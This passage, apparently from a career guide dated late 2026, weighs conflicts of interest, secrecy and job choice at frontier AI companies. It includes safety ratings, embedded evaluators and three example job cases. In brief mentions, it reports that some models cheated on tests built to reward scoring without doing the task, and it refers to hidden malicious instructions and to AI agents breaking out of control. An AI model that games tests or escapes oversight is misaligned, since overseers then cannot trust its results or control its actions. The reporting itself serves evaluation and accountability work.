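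The same objector thought that colleagues would feel more loyalty to an evaluator who was paid like everyone else, and so be more likely to accept a costly decision from her. Another reader replied that a company should act on her estimate of the risk regardless of her loyalty, preferably under rules set in advance. The objector agreed, but doubted that AI companies worked that way. He still favoured paying evaluators in cash.

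Cost is a weaker objection. One reader put mid-level researchers' pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost nearly $600 million a year for 1,000 people, but only about $28 million for 50 evaluators. The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, and the difference in pay might make people reluctant to move into or out of these jobs.

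A larger problem is that evaluators report to people who hold far more shares than they do. Dario Amodei's stake was worth $19.8 billion at the listing price (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*, 2026). On the first day of trading, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor, expects the real test of the company's mission to come when serving the public becomes costly (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

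Anthropic already applies Scholl's principle to the trust that chooses some of its directors. This Long-Term Benefit Trust has "financially disinterested" members, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. But the trust can't dismiss the chief executive, and it doesn't assess individual models.

### Whether Carlsmith should hold shares

When Joe Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic, he promised to try to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. Scholl asked him why he was taking shares at all, since he would help decide how Claude should behave and might conclude it was unsafe to release.

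Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. But he thought the money was too much to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also wanted security, the freedom to pay for his own projects, and help for his family. He planned to accept the shares for now and give them up later if his role or the situation made that seem right. He also worried that safety jobs would attract fewer good researchers if people who took them had to accept much lower pay than their colleagues.

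An Anthropic employee defended holding shares in the company. He said he had never noticed their value affecting him when he argued for something that would cost the company money, and that he had made a binding pledge to give half of them to charity. Others replied that people are poor judges of their own motives, and the survey of trainee doctors supports this. One reader thought Carlsmith had more reason than most employees to refuse shares, because he might one day need the public to see him as impartial.

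Pledging shares to charity changes the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. According to the same employee, Anthropic gives $3 for every $1 that its earlier staff donate, on up to half of their equity. If someone with $10 million in shares pledges half, charities can expect $20 million. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost her $500,000 and the charities $2 million. A generous person might find the charities' loss harder to accept than her own.

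Employees can't quickly end the conflict by selling their shares either. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first results. After that, most must fix the date, price and number of shares at least 30 days before a sale, and many must wait 60 days. These rules make insider trading harder, but they also mean that an employee who discovers a danger will probably still own shares when she has to decide whether to report it.

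### Limits on what employees can say

Some secrecy is justified, but it also affects which research people do. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish.

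A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. If so, outsiders see a biased selection of the company's results even when every published paper is accurate. These accounts come from anonymous former staff of one company, so they show how such a bias can arise but not how common it is.

Carlsmith negotiated terms that require Anthropic to approve what he writes about his work there. He can publish anything else, including other writing about AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications team informally updated on this other writing. If he couldn't write as much as he wants, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

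These terms are generous, but a well-known philosopher can negotiate better ones than most applicants. They also don't remove informal pressure, as Carlsmith acknowledges. An employee may avoid a subject because journalists will treat her opinion as the company's, or because she doesn't want to upset her colleagues. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should choose carefully when to warn of danger, because its warnings carry unusual weight. That is a sensible reason to wait for good evidence, but the company could also use it as an excuse to say nothing.

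According to Yeniçağ, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable but admit their fears in private. Evan Hubinger kept his job after agreeing with Coxon, but he is senior, and a junior employee might be at greater risk. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had agreements barring former staff from criticising the company, but it has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

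### Colleagues who share the company's beliefs

People who think Anthropic makes the world more dangerous are less likely to apply there or stay. A new employee therefore meets many intelligent people who think the company does good, and few who think the opposite. If she treats each colleague's opinion as independent evidence, she will become too confident, because the company and its applicants selected each other partly for this belief.

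The Anthropic employee who defended holding shares thought colleagues, status and the fear of hurting people's feelings all put more pressure on him than money did. Carlsmith had heard complaints of groupthink at Anthropic and of overconfidence about how far it would put safety before profit, but said they were hard to assess from outside. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on pay because it is mostly personal impressions. It is also hard to tell people whose views changed at the company from people who already held those views when they joined.

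Someone may also change her mind because her colleagues are right. They know things about the models that outsiders don't, and Carlsmith does not rule out learning from them. As a check on his judgement, he relies on having published his views before he joined and on staying in touch with people who disagree. His readers can see whether he changes his mind and ask for his reasons. If those reasons also persuade informed people with no stake in Anthropic, they are less likely to be a product of his surroundings.

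Outsiders have biases too. A campaigner who decides that the danger is small may lose supporters, and a researcher at a non-profit needs donors who think it is large. Transformer reports that safety researchers often have friends, former colleagues and partners at the companies, so working elsewhere doesn't guarantee independence. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the research Transformer covers.

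### When a hire looks like an endorsement

If a well-known critic of AI companies joins one, people may conclude that the company acts responsibly. Carlsmith admitted they would be partly right in his case, because he felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some of its competitors'. But he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thought most people there were, and might have pushed harder for regulation. He published his reasons partly to keep people from reading too much into his decision, and said he wouldn't feel obliged to defend the company.

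A long essay can correct this impression only for people who read it, and many more will hear just that he took the job. One reader hoped he would help outsiders judge how far to trust Anthropic, which suggests that people treat such hires as evidence. Nobody has measured how much one hire changes public trust.

### Researchers and donors who depend on one company

Carlsmith fears that if too many safety researchers work at Anthropic, they could come to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and a serious mistake by Anthropic would hurt the whole field. Some of them might also achieve more at a government body or a company with fewer safety staff. But researchers benefit from colleagues who work on the same problems, and Carlsmith also thought his particular job was better at Anthropic than elsewhere.

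People who never work at an AI company could also come to depend on one for money. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If safety charities received 1% of that, they would get about $1.1 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving had committed just over $205 million to work on advanced AI between January 2024 and Transformer's report.

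Charities can't count on this money yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS' *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders can withdraw their pledges, and that the shares fell below their initial price within a week of the listing. A charity that plans to expand with this money has its own financial reason to hope Anthropic's shares don't fall.

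One argument from early 2026 is that such donations could weaken the groups that are supposed to oversee Anthropic, even if every donor is sincere. Employees will support research they consider useful, such as better tests and alignment methods, but few will fund a campaign to shut down their employer. Groups that want strict limits would then grow more slowly. However, Anthropic's staff disagree about many things, and some may fund its critics. Governments and other foundations also pay for safety work.

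The argument's author proposed a test. The argument would gain support if, within five years, Anthropic shares supplied more than 40% of safety charities' funding while groups calling for binding limits grew more slowly than the rest. It would lose support if most funding came from outside the industry and the charities' research led to binding rules for Anthropic.

Existing funders have conflicts too. Scholl asked a leader at Open Philanthropy, who was married to an AI company's president, whether they were doing anything to reduce the conflict, such as exchanging equity for cash. He guessed that the leader might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development were paused. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, have moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit so that they can't profit personally, but the value of the shares still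 affects how much the non-profit can give away.

OpenAI's employees and donors may face the same questions on a larger scale if it goes public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing and that Altman considered going public ill-advised for now. Financial Express still expects the company to explore a listing as early as 2027.

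## Judging a particular job

80,000 Hours thinks a job at a frontier AI company is the best option for some of its readers, but that some of these jobs could do extreme harm. Its rule of thumb is to avoid jobs where one of the main effects of the work is to bring transformative AI (AI that changes society on a vast scale) sooner, at least until people know how to build it safely. It allows exceptions for work that reduces risk by more than it adds.

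The rule separates jobs aimed at reducing risk from all others. The first group includes safety research, information security, some policy research and work on rules for releasing models. 80,000 Hours thinks people in these jobs can reduce risk even if their employer makes the world more dangerous overall. Most other jobs mainly help the company succeed, so the guide advises against them unless the reader trusts its leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. Someone applying for a marketing job therefore has to judge the whole company, while a safety researcher can give more weight to the job itself.

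The answer also depends on the person. 80,000 Hours favours people who understand the risks well, question the effects of their own work and could afford to leave. It suggests keeping friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, because pay and colleagues can change an employee's opinions. Employees should also watch for changes to their jobs. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles instead.

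### What is out of date in the guide

Most of the guide dates from August 2024. It leaves out Chinese developers, several of which now compete near the frontier. It criticises Meta for having no policy on catastrophic risks and for employing Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI safety, as its chief AI scientist. LeCun has since left, and Meta has published a safety framework.

The guide's main example of a company setting a good standard is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the policy's pledge to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar commitments. The guide also credits AI companies with helping to bring about President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump has revoked.

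These changes don't affect the rule of thumb, because it depends on what a job does. They matter more for the guide's claim that a responsible company could be "a huge force for good", since that claim relies on companies keeping their commitments when competition gets harder.

### The dispute over OpenAI's job listings

In July 2024, Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI's jobs on its job board (*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*). Raemon cited the computing power OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, the secret exit agreements, and a former director's account of Sam Altman misleading the board. Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need unusual skill and knowledge of the company, which a public job board couldn't select for.

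Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI. He had already limited the company's listings to security jobs and direct safety work. He said a listing doesn't endorse the employer, and that safety staff could do important work even if they had little power.

Raemon asked how he would recognise a job that was safety work in name only, and guessed there was a 60% chance that one of the listed alignment jobs was mostly capabilities work. Barnes relied on OpenAI's description of the team. He said he might stop listing a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. Outsiders can check both conditions, but someone hired into a misleading role could spend a year there before the board stopped listing the team.

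A commenter doubted that the listings did any good. She argued that anyone who needs a job board to discover a company as famous as OpenAI is unlikely to contribute much to safety. She thought the listings would mostly influence hesitant people who trusted 80,000 Hours.

Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested two lists, one for employers that 80,000 Hours supports and another for any job that might be useful. He would have been more comfortable with the existing job board if a survey had shown that fewer than 10% of its users took a listing as an endorsement. Oliver Habryka liked the idea of separate sections, but he mainly wanted blunt warnings about individual employers. He compared a safety job at OpenAI to working at a tobacco company to make its products less harmful. He thought 80,000 Hours had to be willing to publish negative ratings, as a rating agency does.

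Barnes changed the board's warnings within two days, but nearly three weeks later another commenter couldn't find them. Remmelt Ellen had made a related complaint in the discussion of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. People could go straight from a listing to the company's application page without reading the guide, so he wanted a link to the guide's advice on limiting harm just above the application button.

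An organisation that recommends a job should check what the work involves instead of relying on the employer's description, because applicants will assume it has done so. It should also put its doubts and conflicts of interest where applicants will see them. 80,000 Hours discloses Holden Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic and to its own largest funder in a note to the guide, which applicants coming from the job board may never open.

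### Comparing companies from outside

80,000 Hours advises applicants to look at costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, because a company can easily say that it cares about safety. In 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that these endorsements applied only if several companies in several countries stopped at the same time, and that no company promised to go first. OpenAI's later decision to hold back its largest training run is better evidence, because the company lost time by doing so.

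The guide also recommends AI Lab Watch, a website that compared companies' safety practices and ranked Anthropic first in 2024. Its last reported update was in September 2025. The institute's own, more current index graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers.

The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

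| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | F | D- |
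| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above D+ on it, so ranking first is little evidence that a company is ready for such systems. The top three companies' scores are also close, and readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

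The institute has campaigned against superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists agree it is safe. A reader who rejects such a ban may want to ignore that indicator. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and can't see their spending on security or much of their safety culture.

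The evidence predates the Hugging Face break-in and the pauses that followed. In early December, the Future of Life Institute listed no edition newer than the summer index, so an applicant has to take the events of the past six months into account herself. The comments on each company may help her more than its overall grade. For instance, the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and they wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

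Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, grades models instead of companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests that gave models a chance to score well without doing the task, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. But two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text. Such results can show an applicant where a company's safety work has and hasn't reached its products, but not whether its managers would delay a release.

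### Where else to work

80,000 Hours lists government institutes, non-profits, think tanks and universities as alternatives to AI companies, but their access to frontier models differs greatly. Governments can demand access that others have to negotiate. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted the model's capabilities assessed before a wider release. Institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do both technical and policy work. They pay less than AI companies and struggle to recruit, so a good applicant may make more difference there.

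University researchers usually have the least access, and do much of their work on models whose weights anyone can download. Gray Swan found that these models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, so a result from one kind may not apply to the other. But professors don't depend on a company for their salary, which helps them judge companies independently. Several of the experts behind the institute's index work at universities.

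Advocates don't need access to models, and their prospects improved during 2026. Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, reported no new donations in the quarter before its October filing. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that groups in favour of AI safety had instead become a major source of campaign money.

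In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might attract large majorities in both parties. The Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so they need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House. Someone who can persuade legislators may therefore do more good in Washington than at an AI company, especially if she has no talent for research.

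### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. An embedded evaluator can study unreleased models without taking a salary or shares from the company. She usually can't fix the problems she finds, but she is freer than an employee to tell the public about them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders wanted this. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. They also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

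Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to such arrangements, saying embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

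METR's arrangement is more independent. Anthropic announced it on 15 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The six employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports, but can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it had to remove and whether it agrees. How Anthropic uses its right to request removals matters, because it removed a good deal from METR's November review of Anthropic's pace of development.

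A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each of the six METR researchers. But a small team doesn't have to read everything if it checks specific claims, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends. For example, if a company says it monitors all internal use of a model, evaluators can search for uses that the monitoring misses. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation will achieve little if the findings don't affect the company's decisions.

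OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo and METR. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The arrangement has begun at both companies, but only Anthropic has given outsiders something close to what it promised. The arrangement also offers very few jobs so far, which limits it as an alternative for applicants.

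### An alignment researcher at a company with a strong safety team

Suppose Anthropic offers an alignment researcher a job aimed at reducing risk. The company has the best grade in the index, but she still has to find out whether her work would be used. She could ask the team which of its recent results changed a released model, and what its members are allowed to publish.

Her main doubt should be how much she would add. Anthropic already has many safety researchers and spent the autumn moving more than 100 other staff to safety and security. If METR also offers her a job with access to Anthropic, she could study many of the same problems while remaining independent. A company with few safety staff might need her more, but only if its managers would let her work on the right problems.

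Advocates of joining would tell her to accept if she is a much better researcher than evaluator or policy adviser. Critics would say that her results will improve Anthropic's products and her name will improve its reputation, so she should work for an evaluator or campaign for regulation. The two sides disagree about whether alignment research improves AI's safety faster than its capabilities, and about whether Anthropic would stop if the research failed.

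The job is defensible if she has good reason to think her research will protect people from more than faulty products. But if she would do the work about equally well at METR, that job is better, because her findings would be harder for Anthropic to suppress and she would add less to its commercial success.

### A training engineer who wants experience for later safety work

An engineer plans to spend two years running the computer systems that train a company's largest models, then move to safety. This job directly speeds up AI development, so it fails the rule of thumb. The guide quotes an anonymous adviser who defended such jobs because one person adds little. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would increase the total by only 1/6,000.

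That figure treats everyone as equally important. Suppose instead that the engineer joins a team of 100 that produces half of her company's progress, and that the company produces a quarter of all progress at the frontier. If everyone on the team contributes equally, her share is

1/100 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/800,

or 7.5 times as much as the adviser's figure suggests. It is still a small share, but her later contribution to safety may be small too.

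She also might never switch. Suppose her work does 1 unit of harm a year, or 2 in total, and the experience would let her do 1 extra unit of good a year during five years of safety work. The plan breaks even only if her chance of switching is at least

2 / 5 = 40%.

If a harmless job elsewhere would give her half the benefit, the company job adds only 2.5 units over five years, so her chance of switching has to be at least 2 / 2.5 = 80%. As alternatives, 80,000 Hours suggests firms that build AI products without advancing the frontier, where she could learn some of the same skills.

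Advocates disagree about this case. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule out the argument but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical work. The anonymous adviser thought that speeding up AI a little would harm safety less than having better-prepared people would help it. Critics reply that the person taking the job would do the harm first and might never produce the benefit.

Anthropic's transfers in 2026 partly support her plan by showing that companies move engineers who build and run models into safety work. But managers chose the timing, and she can't count on them to do it again. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, she may also have little time to use what she learned. Her plan is the weakest of the three unless she can arrange the move to safety work in advance and can't learn the skills elsewhere.

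### A security engineer at a company she distrusts

A security engineer might be offered a job protecting model weights at a company whose leaders she doesn't trust. 80,000 Hours guesses that such work does good no matter how responsible the company is, because a thief could do great damage with a powerful model. Barnes used the same argument to keep OpenAI's security jobs on his job board. Even a reckless company doesn't want competitors to steal its models, so her managers would share her goal. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing weights from American companies.

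A candidate for a security job can't judge from the AI Safety Index whether the company takes security seriously. She would learn more by asking how much it spends on security, which attackers it expects to stop, and whether security staff can halt a training run. The power to halt a run also matters because a security engineer may have to stop the company's own AI agents from breaking out.

Raemon weakly disagreed with Barnes about security jobs, arguing that if OpenAI needs good security staff, it should find them without help from people who want to put pressure on it. Good security can also help a reckless company keep going. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their models before they train more powerful ones. Under such a law, security work might allow the next training run to start.

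Advocates would reply that the company will probably train the model anyway, and that everyone is worse off if someone steals it. Their argument is strong if the company would train the model even with poor security. If a law or the company's own rules required good security before training, critics would have the better argument, because refusing to help could delay a dangerous model.

Even though she distrusts the company, she can reasonably take the job under the rules of late 2026 if it gives her enough money and authority to protect the weights. She should reconsider if her managers cite security to hide dangers from their own staff or from outside evaluators. An offer from a company she trusts more would be better if its models are equally dangerous and just as badly protected, since she would prevent a similar theft without strengthening the one she distrusts.
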